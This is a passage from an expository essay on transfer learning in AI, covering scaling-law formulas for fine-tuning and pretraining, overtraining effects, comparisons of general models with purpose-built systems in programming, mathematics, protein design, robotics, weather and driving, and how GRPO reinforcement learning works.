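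Hernandez and colleagues also extended the formula to a model the size of GPT-3 with a single character of Python, as a stand-in for no examples. They estimated that pretraining on English was worth about 370 million characters of Python, and that providing 300 characters of examples multiplied this by 2.8. That would fit with GPT-3 doing better when its prompt contained examples. But the estimate is speculative, because it applies the formula to a model about a hundred times larger than any they trained, with far less data, and treats text in a prompt as if it were fine-tuning data.

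### What the formula does not cover

The fit holds only when task data is scarce, which Hernandez and colleagues defined as at most a tenth of the amount a model needs to get close to its best possible performance. They tested only Python as the target and couldn't say whether other pairs of pretraining and task data would follow the same pattern. They considered English and Python fairly distant, although Python files contain English comments and function names. They also tuned their training settings for English text, and with the smallest datasets, training finished before the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) reached its planned value.

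They measured loss, which is an average over all tokens, but a user wants a program that works. A model could lower its loss by predicting indentation and variable names better and still write programs that fail. Success does tend to improve as loss falls. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues at Apple found in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) that a simple power law could predict accuracy on several popular benchmarks directly from training compute, for models with up to 17 billion weights. But those benchmarks have agreed answers, and the study did not measure how much task data transfer saves.

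The experiments also involved no reinforcement learning. Forecasters have nevertheless used this formula to estimate the cost of training models for long tasks.

### The transfer gap

Hernandez and colleagues kept the pretraining data fixed and varied the size of the model, so their formula cannot show what more pretraining would do. Barnett (2024), in *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer*, did the reverse. Working at the research group Epoch AI, Barnett took 15 saved copies of one model, Pythia, from different points in its pretraining. The model had 2.8 billion weights throughout. Barnett fine-tuned each copy on datasets of different sizes and fitted the results with a formula from earlier work on images:

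$$L(p,f) = (A\,p^{-\alpha} + G)\,f^{-\beta} + E.$$

Here $p$ is the number of pretraining steps and $f$ is the number of fine-tuning data points (up to 1,100). $E$ is the loss that no amount of data can remove, because some of the text is unpredictable. As pretraining continues, $A\,p^{-\alpha}$ shrinks towards zero and leaves $G$, the *transfer gap*. A large gap means the model depends heavily on task data however long it is pretrained.

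The table's last column is the loss above $E$ that would remain after unlimited pretraining and fine-tuning on 1,000 data points, calculated from Barnett's fitted values.

| Fine-tuning data | Gap $G$ | $\beta$ | $E$ | Remaining loss above $E$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fictional biographies | 2.570 | 0.123 | 0.538 | 1.10 |
| Statistics textbook | 1.305 | 0.126 | 1.367 | 0.55 |
| Enron company emails | 0.595 | 0.159 | 1.373 | 0.20 |
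| House cat genome | 0.548 | 0.228 | 2.677 | 0.11 |
| Recent maths papers | 0.166 | 0.059 | 1.758 | 0.11 |

The biographies had the largest gap. Barnett had GPT-3.5 write them about people in an invented universe, so pretraining could teach Pythia how a biography usually reads but not the facts. By the end of Pythia's pretraining, the term $A\,p^{-\alpha}$ had fallen to about 0.05 for this dataset, while the gap was 2.57. Unlimited further pretraining would therefore remove only about 2% of the loss above $E$, while ten times as many biographies would remove about 25%. For the maths papers, unlimited further pretraining would remove about 20%, and ten times as many papers about 13%. A developer should collect more task data for a task like the biographies and consider more pretraining for one like the maths papers, depending on what each costs.

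Barnett had expected a large gap for the cat genome, since DNA is nothing like ordinary text, but the gap was smaller than for the statistics textbook. He attributed this to the high value of $E$. If most of a sequence is effectively random for the model, there is little to learn, and so little for pretraining to miss. A list of random digits would have almost no transfer gap either. A small gap is therefore poor evidence that a model can do anything useful in a field. The estimate of $E$ also comes from only one model and small datasets, so some of the apparent randomness could be structure that this model failed to find.

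Barnett thought the gap might shrink as models grow, which would fit the Python results, but did not test other model sizes. Knowing the gap would be most useful for jobs with scarce data, such as general-purpose robotics, but these five datasets are very different from such jobs.

### Images, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

Yang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Data-Efficient Visual Transfer Learning*, studied small image classifiers, with 2.5 to 38 million weights. They pretrained these on up to about 1.2 million ImageNet photographs, fine-tuned them on four smaller collections, and fitted the error rate as

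$$\text{error} = a\,D_p^{-\alpha} + b\,M^{-\beta} + c\,D_f^{-\gamma} + E_\infty,$$

where $D_p$ is the amount of pretraining data, $M$ the model size and $D_f$ the amount of fine-tuning data. $E_\infty$ is the error that always remains, and the other symbols are fitted constants.

In this formula, the three contributions add up. If a shortage of task images accounts for ten percentage points of error, no amount of pretraining can reduce those ten points. In Barnett's formula, pretraining does reduce the part of the loss that depends on task data, until only the gap is left. The two formulas can fit similar experiments but give very different predictions for a much larger model or a much smaller dataset.

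For three of the four collections, the exponent for pretraining data was between 0.41 and 0.62. For CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten categories, it was 10.1, which would mean that doubling the pretraining data cuts that part of the error more than a thousandfold. The fit may have been unable to determine the exponent because this part of the error was already close to zero. That seems likelier than Yang and colleagues' suggestion that simple images benefit unusually strongly from pretraining.

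For language models, a 2024 formula called the Rectified Scaling Law expresses the head start as a separate number. As *Scaling Laws of Synthetic Data for Language Models* (2025) explains, it adds a "pre-learned data size" $D_l$ to the usual power law for fine-tuning:

$$L(D) = \frac{B}{D_l + D^{\beta}} + E.$$

If $D_l$ is 100 and $\beta$ is 0.5, going from 1 example to 100 raises the denominator only from 101 to 110, so the loss above $E$ falls by about 8%. Going from 100 examples to 100,000 raises the denominator to 416 and reduces that loss by nearly three quarters. A developer who stopped after the first 100 examples could wrongly conclude that fine-tuning doesn't work for the task.

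Fine-tuning examples from one domain can also partly substitute for examples from another. *Data Mixing Optimization for Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2025) estimates this effect using effective data transferred, then uses the estimates to choose how much data from each domain to include.

In reinforcement learning, the scarce resource is often problems with checkable answers. Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, trained Qwen2.5 models with between 0.5 and 72 billion weights on more than 50,000 maths problems. They fitted

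$$\log L = -k(N)\log X + E(N), \qquad k(N) = \frac{K_{\max}}{1 + N_0/N}.$$

$L$ is now the share of test problems that the model gets wrong, and $X$ is either the amount of data or the amount of computation. If $k$ were 0.1, for example, ten times as much data would reduce the error rate from 50% to about 40%. Larger models have a higher $k$, so they learn more from each problem, but $k$ grows more slowly above about 32 billion weights and approaches a maximum. An equation of the same form also fitted the results for Llama 3 models, although they solved fewer problems.

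Tan and colleagues also kept the total amount of training fixed and reduced the number of different problems. Using each problem up to 25 times did no significant harm, but using each one 100 times led to overfitting. This suggests that 2,000 problems used 25 times each could train a model about as well as 50,000 used once. That is encouraging for tasks with few examples, as long as someone can score every attempt.

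Longer pretraining also seems to make reinforcement learning (RL) more productive. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) used chess to test this with little computation in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*. They pretrained models on human games, fine-tuned them on worked lines of play, and then used RL on puzzles with a single correct solution. Over the range they tested, each tenfold increase in RL computation added a roughly constant amount to the score, and that amount was larger for models pretrained on more games. A language model with a billion weights showed the same pattern in maths when they increased its pretraining from 10 billion to 200 billion tokens.

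*An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026) gives one possible reason, based on a theoretical model of the process. Pretraining data determines the features that the later stages rely on, and in this model the lowest achievable error is inversely proportional to the square root of the amount of that data. Four times as much pretraining data would halve this error.

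The kind of pretraining data can matter more than the size of the model. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) started with a one-billion-weight model pretrained on 50 billion tokens. Adding 10 billion tokens rich in maths increased the model's later gains from RL on maths problems substantially more than making it four times larger. The larger size mostly raised the score before RL began. This favours pretraining on material close to the task, but many new tasks have no such material.

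### Ossification and negative transfer

Pretraining can also make a model worse at its new task. Hernandez and colleagues saw this in their smallest models. With more than 100 million characters of Python, models with a million weights did better when trained from scratch, so $D_T$ was negative. Some small pretrained models never caught up with those trained from scratch, even with 10 or 100 times as much Python as should have been nearly enough for their size.

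Hernandez and colleagues called this *ossification*, because the weights seemed to have set in a form that suited English and could no longer adapt well. A small model has little spare capacity, so features learned for English may take up room that Python needs. The researchers did not try to fix the problem by adjusting the training settings, and they thought large models might behave differently. Ossification appeared only when there was enough data to train without pretraining, so it matters little for tasks with scarce data, which need transfer most.

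*Negative transfer* means that earlier training harms later performance. It can occur when two tasks look alike but follow different rules, as with the lease department's break clauses. The model then makes confident mistakes until it has trained on enough new examples. Specialised training can also harm related skills. After Tan and colleagues trained their models on maths, the larger ones became worse at logic puzzles, and scores on coding and science questions barely rose.

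### When longer pretraining makes fine-tuning harder

Pretraining on about 20 tokens of text per weight makes the best use of a fixed amount of compute, but developers often use many more because a small, heavily trained model is cheaper to run. Meta trained Llama 3 8B on 15 trillion tokens, or nearly 1,900 per weight. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) found that the extra pretraining can be counterproductive. They fine-tuned copies of OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion weights, saved at different points in pretraining, to follow instructions.

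Before fine-tuning, the copy pretrained on 3 trillion tokens was better than the one pretrained on 2.3 trillion. After fine-tuning on a set of assistant conversations, it was up to 3% worse than the other copy at following instructions and about 2% worse on science questions. Overall, it performed at the level of a copy pretrained on 1.5 trillion tokens. Springer and colleagues called this *catastrophic overtraining*. They did not see it in a model with 7 billion weights pretrained on up to 3 trillion tokens.

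"Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune" suggests that longer pretraining makes a model more sensitive to any change in its weights. In tests on much smaller models, adding random noise of a fixed size to the weights did steadily more damage as pretraining went on. Extra pretraining still helped at first, because the model improved faster than its sensitivity grew, but later the growing sensitivity outweighed the improvement. Fine-tuning with smaller steps reduced the damage, but the model sometimes learned less of the new task.

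An approximation in Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, shows what determines the damage:

$$L_{\text{after}} - L_{\text{before}} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert\Delta\rVert^2\,\kappa.$$

The left side is the increase in loss on the original pretraining data. $\Delta$ is the change that fine-tuning makes to the weights, and $\kappa$ is the *sharpness*, or how steeply the loss curves upwards in the direction of that change. If one model is three times as sharp as another, a change of the same size increases its loss by about three times as much.

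Several replies blame the way developers usually end pretraining, which is to reduce the learning rate. This improves the pretrained model but leaves it in a sharper region. In *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) found that sharpness and forgetting in one three-billion-weight model jumped when its learning rate began to fall. They acknowledged that this evidence is correlational and that they had mostly studied small models.

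Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*, tested a remedy: keeping the learning rate constant instead of decaying it. Their models scored lower than the best conventional ones before fine-tuning but higher afterwards, by an average of 0.3 points with 1 billion weights and 1.1 points with 8 billion. When they extended pretraining to 2 trillion tokens, the smaller model's advantage was 0.7 points. These gains are small and don't show whether longer pretraining still hurts at a constant rate.

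The learning rate probably isn't the whole explanation. Springer and colleagues reduced it to zero for every model in their controlled experiments, and the models with longer pretraining were still more sensitive.

Watts and colleagues, who include several members of Springer's team, tried a training method that favours flatter regions. In a model with 60 million weights, it cut forgetting after fine-tuning on code by 80%, and the model learned the code equally well. The advantage grew with longer pretraining, where ordinary training had caused the most trouble. They then took a billion-weight model already trained on 4 trillion tokens and used the method for only a final 50 billion. This reduced forgetting after fine-tuning on maths by 31%. Overtraining therefore looks at least partly avoidable, even late in pretraining.

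Developers may also have good reasons to accept some of this harm. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) argues that overtraining is the best use of computation when the budget includes generating many answers to each question, because a smaller model can make more attempts with the same amount of computation.

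## Where general models have replaced purpose-built systems, and where they have not

A general model can beat a purpose-built system and still depend on a great deal of work that people did for that one task. They may have supplied any of four things. The *architecture* is the design of the network, such as one that explicitly tracks the distances between parts of a protein. The *data* are examples of the task, or problems to practise on. The *scaffold* is the software around the model, which might split a problem into parts, collect many answers and choose among them. The *checker*, such as hidden tests for a computer program or a laboratory measurement, separates good results from bad ones during training or in use.

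None of these has to be a breakthrough. A firm that fine-tunes a model on a few hundred labelled clauses has supplied data, but it followed a known recipe. A stricter test is whether the task needed a task-specific breakthrough, meaning something that nobody knew how to make beforehand and that has little use elsewhere. A search method that works only on geometry problems would count, whereas a page explaining how to send commands to a robot arm would not. Data are the hardest of the four to judge from outside, because a developer may have collected thousands of practice problems in a field long before any user tries the model on it, and the model then seems to the user to have generalised.

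### Competitive programming

In programming contests, entrants write programs that must pass hidden tests within limits on time and memory. DeepMind's AlphaCode systems generated up to a million candidate programs per problem, and a hand-designed procedure then picked ten to submit. OpenAI took a similar approach with o1-ioi, the system it entered in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a contest for secondary-school students. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) compares o1-ioi with o1, the general reasoning model it was built on, and with o1's successor, o3.

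OpenAI first gave o1 extra reinforcement learning on hard programming problems. Its engineers then split each contest problem into the subtasks that judges score separately, and had the model write 10,000 programs and 256 random test inputs for each subtask. The system grouped programs that produced the same outputs on all the test inputs, then ranked the groups using a scoring formula whose weights the engineers had tuned on problems from earlier years. It submitted up to 50 programs per problem, starting with the hardest subtask.

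The table gives ratings from simulated contests on CodeForces, a competition website, and the share of human competitors below each rating.

| System | Rating | Percentile |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, without reasoning training | 808 | 11 |
| o1 | 1673 | 89 |
| o1-ioi, extra training only | 1807 | 93 |
| o1-ioi, discarding programs that fail the public tests | 2092 | 96 |
| o1-ioi, full hand-designed strategy | 2214 | 98 |
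| o3, no hand-designed strategy | 2724 | 99.8 |

At the olympiad, o1-ioi scored 213 points out of 600, around the middle of the field. Submitting 50 of its programs at random would have earned about 156. When OpenAI later allowed 10,000 submissions per problem, the score rose to 362, just over the gold-medal threshold of about 360. The model had therefore often written a good enough program, but the scaffold had not selected it.

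On the same problems, o3 scored 395.64 with 50 submissions. OpenAI sampled 1,024 programs per problem and submitted the 50 on which o3 had used the most computation, without dividing the problems into subtasks or clustering the programs. During its reasoning, o3 often wrote a slow but simple program and compared its outputs with those of its faster solution. This check replaces part of the procedure that engineers had designed for o1-ioi, and o3 learned to do it through reinforcement learning.

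This is good evidence that enough training can make an elaborate scaffold unnecessary. It is weaker evidence that scaffolds are useless, since OpenAI did not try the old strategy with o3. The olympiad comparison also took place after the event and used a later version of o3 with fresher training data, although the contest fell after that version's training cut-off and OpenAI searched for leaked problems. Programming also has unusually plentiful data and checkers. Contest organisers have written thousands of problems with test suites, so a developer can run reinforcement learning at scale without inventing a way to score the answers.

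Developers who start from weaker models still use specialised methods. Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, reached gold level at IOI 2025 with gpt-oss-120b, a model whose weights anyone can download. Their scaffold, like OpenAI's of the year before, generated many programs, clustered them by behaviour, ranked the clusters and submitted programs from them in rotation. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (2026) describes a more specialised system, which uses curated problems, synthetic worked solutions, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and a procedure for repeatedly correcting answers. Its developers used IOI 2025 to choose among these adaptations, so IOI 2026 is the cleaner test of the finished system. Specialised work still improves performance here, but much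 of the improvement brings weaker models to a level that a stronger general model can reach without it.

### Mathematics

Google DeepMind replaced its own purpose-built mathematics systems within a year. *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) describes two of them, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, and their results on the 2024 Olympiad. AlphaProof combined a pretrained language model with the reinforcement-learning method behind AlphaZero, and searched for proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. AlphaGeometry 2 paired a language model with a symbolic engine that deduces facts about geometric figures. Together they solved four of the six problems and scored 28 points out of 42, one point short of gold. People first had to translate the problems into formal language, and some solutions took up to three days, while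 human contestants get two sessions of four and a half hours.

AlphaGeometry 2 fails the strict test because its engine works only for geometry. AlphaProof is harder to classify because its design would suit any mathematics expressible in Lean, but hardly anything else.

At the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, an advanced version of Gemini, Google's general model, solved five of the six problems and scored 35 points, enough for a gold medal. It worked in ordinary language and within the contest's time limit. DeepMind had trained it with reinforcement learning on problem-solving and theorem-proving data, given it access to a curated collection of good solutions, and included general advice about olympiad problems in its instructions. An experimental OpenAI reasoning model also scored 35, according to three former medallists whom OpenAI asked to grade it. OpenAI credited general-purpose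 reinforcement learning and more computation while the model was answering. Neither model used the special architecture or formal search of earlier systems, but developers still supplied mathematical data and, in Gemini's case, advice.

Open problems are a better test of doing something new than olympiad problems, which have known solutions and resemble earlier olympiad problems. In September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize problem, about whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. About 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours, according to the Live Science article *Why would you ruin your career?*, published that month. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of Buckmaster's unpublished work, which OpenAI denies having seen. If Buckmaster is right, people supplied an important idea as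 well as the problem.

Another 2026 proof, of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture in quantum computing theory, came from a startup called Physical Superintelligence. *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (The Quantum Insider, 2026) reports that the startup's research system, built around a non-public Anthropic model, found the proof on the third day of a run. Both results involved a substantial scaffold. But these scaffolding methods can be reused for other theorems, because teams of agents that divide up work can attack many kinds of problem and Lean can check a proof in any branch of mathematics.

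The best argument for generality is the variety of the results. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), the LessWrong writer djbinder counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved in six months, during a wave of AI results. Developers are unlikely to have invented a separate method for each. But they may well have trained the models heavily on mathematics as a whole, and the proofs don't show how much of that training was needed to find them. These cases support transfer from solved problems to unsolved ones within mathematics, a narrower claim than transfer from web text to mathematics.

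### Proteins

General models arrived recently in protein design, where specialised models are still used. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, and a drug developer may want a small protein whose shape sticks to a chosen target. Since 2023, the usual tools have included RFdiffusion, a specialised neural network that generates suitable shapes. In November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* presented designs that the company's general models had produced using reasoning and code.

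In the main laboratory test, GPT-6.2 received the three-dimensional structures of five target proteins and designed small proteins to bind to them. For one target, the immune receptor IL-7Rα, the model first proposed ways a designed protein and the receptor might fit together, then wrote and ran programs to explore shapes and amino acids that would support those fits. Specialised models supplied the amino-acid sequences for the test and chose the candidates to send to the laboratory. Onava, a protein company, then made and tested 322 designs. 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), a Chinese news report, reports that 35 of them (10.9%) bound to their targets, compared with 19% in the original RFdiffusion paper.

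That comparison is rough, because binding rates depend heavily on the target. In OpenAI's test, 18 of the 35 binders were for one target, IL-17A, and only one was for TrkA, according to oaoage's *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026), a Japanese summary. The 10.9% is also the success rate of a pipeline that included specialised models. Filtering out poor candidates raises the success rate among the rest, so GPT-6.2 would probably have done worse without those models.

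The success rate was higher in a second experiment, which required less invention because the models started with proteins that already worked. The models rewrote the binding loops of six nanobodies (small antibodies), and 128 of the 182 new versions (70%) bound. Of 272 redesigned fragments of five therapeutic antibodies, 179 (66%) still bound to their targets.

In computer-based tests, 43.7% of the designs from OpenAI's strongest internal model met the requirements of MotifBench, a benchmark for designing proteins around a given structural feature. The figure was 27.8% for RFdiffusion and slightly lower for GPT-6.2. GPT-6.2 also correctly predicted how small molecules dock to proteins 93% of the time, against 50% for DiffDock-L, a specialised model. However, some benchmark answers may have been in the training data, and designs that pass a computer test may fail in the laboratory. OpenAI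 had already raised the second concern when it presented GPT-4b micro, an earlier specialised model that it trained on protein sequences together with evolutionary and functional information. It considered computer evaluations of protein models often of limited value because it was unclear whether better scores meant more useful proteins.

GPT-6.2 therefore needed no protein-specific architecture to produce shapes that could lead to real binders, but it did rely on a specialised scaffold and a physical checker. Laboratory testing covered only the first step towards a drug. A useful protein must be stable, bind to its target and little else, have the intended effect in the body, and do no harm.

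### Robots

Transfer to robotics is harder because the web has plenty of text and pictures but almost no records of motor commands. Google's SayCan (2022) avoided this problem by using a language model only as a planner. When asked to clean up a spill, the model could list steps such as fetching a rag, but separate software had to move the arm. Google's researchers then took a language model that could process images and trained it further on 130,000 robot demonstrations (Williams, 2026, *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*). The resulting model, RT-2, took a camera image and an instruction and output numbers specifying where the gripper should go.

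Brohan and colleagues (2023) measured how much pretraining contributed to their RT-2 model by removing it and repeating the tests on unfamiliar objects, backgrounds and rooms. A version with 5 billion weights succeeded 9% of the time when they trained it from scratch on robot data, and 42% when they started from web-pretrained weights. A version with 55 billion weights succeeded 52% of the time when they fine-tuned it on robot data alone, and 63% when they mixed in web data. The web data helped the robot recognise things and interpret requests, but RT-2 did not learn any kinds of movement beyond those in the demonstrations. The largest version was also slow, issuing only one to three commands a second.

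Later models support the same division. The robotics company Physical Intelligence trained π0.5 (2025) on web data and on recordings from many kinds of robot, then had it tidy homes it had never seen. When the company left out the web data, performance on whole chores changed little, but the robot got worse at following requests that named unfamiliar objects. Google's Gemini Robotics team (2025) fine-tuned its model on eight new short tasks. It succeeded more than 70% of the time on seven of them, with only 100 demonstrations or fewer for each. The experiment does not show how much of the benefit came from web pretraining and how much from the team's earlier robot data.

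These models all had robot-specific training, and usually some robot-specific architecture. *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, September 2026) tested whether a general model could control a robot without either. Zhang and colleagues connected GPT-6 Astra to a simulated two-armed robot and let the model choose each target position for the grippers. Ordinary geometric software worked out the joint movements. The model received camera images, the robot's state, general operating advice and a description of how each task was scored. They did no fine-tuning.

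Astra completed 22.5% of 2,100 trials across the 42 tasks of RoboDojo, a robot benchmark, which put it above all 40 robot-control models on the public leaderboard. The table compares its success rates, in per cent, with those of the two highest-ranked specialised models.

| Kind of task | GPT-6 Astra | DM0.5 | GalaxeaVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalisation | 30.5 | 11.0 | 12.8 |
| Precision | 4.0 | 16.8 | 20.4 |
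| Long sequences | 8.3 | 19.5 | 32.3 |
| Memory | 38.7 | 47.4 | 7.3 |
| Open-ended | 31.0 | 2.1 | 1.6 |
| Average | 22.5 | 19.3 | 14.9 |

Astra's lead depends on the open-ended tasks. Averaged over the other four categories, DM0.5 scored higher, with 23.7% to Astra's 20.4%. Astra solved equations with blocks in 40% of trials but built a tower in only 2%, while the best specialised model built one in 79%. In one failed attempt, Astra knocked over the tower while reaching for the next block. The specialised models were also at a disadvantage because they did not receive the written descriptions that Astra got. Astra's overall success rate fell when it was given a demonstration of the task.

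GPT-5.5 completed only 0.9% of the tasks with the same software, so something had changed between it and Astra. Vedder writes in *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda* that Astra was the first public model of its kind to be pretrained on first-person video and on recordings of people steering robots by remote control. If so, OpenAI did supply task data, though in pretraining rather than in fine-tuning, and the result is weaker evidence than it first seems that skills from text, images and code transferred to robot arms.

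Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) contains evidence for both explanations. Playground, a company that evaluates robot models, combines results from many benchmarks into one rating. Across 21 language models, those that were better at coding usually controlled robots better too, as expected if general skill carries over. The rank correlation was 0.81, where 1 would mean identical rankings. But GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, rated 382 points higher than its coding scores predicted, which corresponds to about nine times the predicted odds of outscoring a rival. Claude Fable 5.2 was 190 points above its prediction, while Gemini 4 Carbon and Kimi K3.1 Pro were close to theirs. Playground suspects that some laboratories now fine-tune their models for robots, but says that public results cannot identify the cause. General skill probably explains much of the ranking,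 and robot data probably explains much of the recent jump at the top.

Physical robots tolerate fewer mistakes than simulated ones. Zhang and colleagues stopped their hardware tests after 33 trials because Astra kept ordering movements that damaged the equipment. *The Bitter Lesson Comes to Robotics* (Leet, Menon and colleagues, 2026) tested nine general models on six tasks with real robot arms, using software guards on the movements and allowing at most 40 actions per attempt. The best models averaged 45–48% of the available points, mostly for partial progress, such as getting two of three objects into a safe. Complete success was rare. GPT-6 Astra graded the videos, including those of its own attempts. The best score doubled about every 54 days between July and October, but this trend is based on a few models over a few months.

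In tests by the robotics company XDOF, described in 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 41.2% over 16 two-armed tasks, up from 19.6% for GPT-6 Astra two months earlier. It unfolded a T-shirt, which no model had managed in 143 earlier attempts. General models now rank first and second in Playground's index. But on a set of especially hard real-robot tasks, the top model finished one in ten, and each success took about 30 minutes and $115 of computation.

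At that speed and price, a general model is more useful alongside a specialised one. In *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (Galbot Team, 2026), Astra corrected the choice of target and set up the contact, and π0.5 then carried out the movement. This combination succeeded on 48% of a subset of RoboDojo tasks and used a little over half as many tokens as direct control. Researchers disagree about how long models will need to be combined this way. Chong Zhang of ETH Zurich told Williams that one large model could well handle both reasoning and movement. Zeyu Shen of Princeton replied that Astra reacts too slowly to sudden changes and is too large to run on board, so a robot would need a small local model in case its connection failed.

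A general model could also build a specialised system. Leet and colleagues cite simulation experiments by Berman and colleagues in which language models either moved a robot directly or wrote, trained and supervised a separate controller. Direct control was less reliable. The second method looks like Drexler's service for developing new services, with a general model as the developer. If it works widely, purpose-built systems could remain common even as each takes less human effort to build.

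### Where purpose-built systems keep the lead

Hurricane forecasting still relies on purpose-built systems. Google DeepMind's cyclone model forecasts three days ahead about as well as earlier models forecast two days ahead, as AFP reported in *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026), and the US National Hurricane Center ranks it among its best tools. The model's inputs and outputs are maps of wind, pressure and temperature, and a language model has no obvious advantage in predicting how such maps change over the next six hours.

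Transfer still matters inside the system. Hurricanes are rare, so a network trained only on them would have few examples. The version DeepMind released in 2025 learned from decades of reconstructed global weather and a database of nearly 5,000 cyclones. Ordinary weather obeys the same physics as hurricanes, which makes it a good source domain in the sense of Ben-David and colleagues. The pretraining is broad for meteorology, but the architecture and data are specific to weather.

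General models have not replaced purpose-built systems in protein structure prediction either. DeepMind designed AlphaFold 2, which won the field's main competition in 2020, around the geometry of proteins. It compares a protein with related sequences from other species, because amino acids that touch each other tend to change together during evolution. Researchers at Meta later tried replacing that comparison with a language model pretrained on protein sequences. Their system, ESMFold, was much faster but less accurate on the 2020 competition's proteins, with an average score of 0.68 against AlphaFold 2's 0.85, where 1 is a perfect match. The GPT-6 models are also weak at predicting a whole structure from its sequence, as oaoage notes, though they do well at several design tasks. They can call a structure predictor as a tool, so there is little reason to replace it.

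Driverless cars combine all four kinds of task-specific work. Waymo, which runs the largest driverless taxi service in the United States, has its own sensors, maps, simulators and many millions of miles of driving data. It also uses pretrained parts. *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a fast network that combines camera, lidar and radar signals, and a vision-language model that Waymo trained using Gemini. The vision-language model helps with rare scenes that require some knowledge of the world, such as a burning vehicle ahead. A car has to react within a fraction of a second, and a mistake can kill someone, so general models are currently too slow to do the driving. They are more likely to be useful in unusual situations for which Waymo has few examples.

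### Ngo's predictions after six years

In 2020, Ngo expected developers to reach superhuman driving first by optimising directly for the task. This has held up fairly well. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Fortune, 2026) reports that Waymo analysed more than 270 million driverless miles and found 82% fewer injury crashes than among comparable human drivers. The comparison is Waymo's own and covers the places where it has chosen to drive. In November 2026, California barred Waymo's cars from freeways after several drove into a construction closure. The cars could fairly be called superhuman within their service area, on most roads. Waymo mostly took the route Ngo expected, adding a pretrained model late to handle rare scenes.

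Ngo thought the task-based approach might automate most of the work in mathematics. It produced the silver-medal systems of 2024, but general models overtook them a year later and have since solved major open problems. Ngo had expected generalisation to be decisive mainly where data is scarce, so his argument did not require it to succeed in mathematics this early. Part of his reasoning still holds, because mathematics has plentiful problems and reliable checkers, and developers used both to train the general models. His two approaches worked well together, which the idea of a spectrum between them does not quite capture.

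Medicine looks similar, though the evidence is narrower. Microsoft's diagnostic system MAI-DxO, a scaffold around general language models, asks questions and orders tests in simulated cases. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reports that it diagnosed 83% of very hard cases correctly, against 36% for general physicians with reference materials. When Microsoft tested an earlier version in 2025, OpenAI's o3 alone diagnosed about 79% of such cases correctly, and the best configuration of the scaffold raised this to about 86%, so the general model accounted for most of the performance. These studies test diagnosis from written cases and largely leave out examining, treating and reassuring patients.

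Law is the hardest of the four to score. Harvey, a company that sells AI tools to law firms, had worked with OpenAI on a custom model for case law. In May 2025 it announced that seven general models now beat its original system on its own benchmark of legal work. That result favours general models, but the benchmark covers work that lawyers can mark quickly. A lawyer who drafts an unusual clause may not learn whether it holds until the parties dispute it years later.

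## What reinforcement learning adds to a pretrained model

The general models that reached gold-medal level in mathematics and programming had gone through reinforcement learning (RL) on problems with checkable answers. Researchers disagree about whether this training teaches a model to solve problems it couldn't solve before or only makes it reliable at problems it could already solve occasionally. If RL only improves reliability, pretraining would set the limit on which new tasks a model can learn.

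### Learning from scored attempts

Fine-tuning needs somebody to write good answers, whereas RL needs only a way to recognise them. Take the problem "How many positive whole numbers divide 360?" Since 360 = 2³ × 3² × 5, the answer is 4 × 3 × 2 = 24. A widely used training method is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which researchers at DeepSeek introduced in 2024. The model writes a group of answers to the problem, say eight, each with its own reasoning. A program compares each final number with 24 and gives a reward $r_i$ of 1 or 0. GRPO then works out how much better or worse each answer did than the group as a whole:

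$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}.$$

If two of the eight answers are correct, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct answer gets a score of +1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.58. Training adjusts the weights to increase

$$\sum_i A_i \log p(y_i \mid x),$$

where $x$ is the problem and $y_i$ is an answer. This makes every token of the correct answers more likely and every token of the wrong ones less likely. A cap limits how much one update can change a token's probability. The model then moves on to other problems and writes new answers with its adjusted weights. An older method, PPO, trains a second network to estimate how well the model should do on each problem. GRPO uses the group average instead.

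The program checks only the final number, so nothing in the reward identifies which step of the reasoning was right. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, explain how comparing answers can still separate good habits from bad ones. Suppose $n$ of $G$ answers are correct, and some habit appears in $k^+$ of the correct answers and $k^-$ of the wrong ones. The push that the habit receives is proportional to

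$$\frac{k^+}{n} - \frac{k^-}{G-n}.$$

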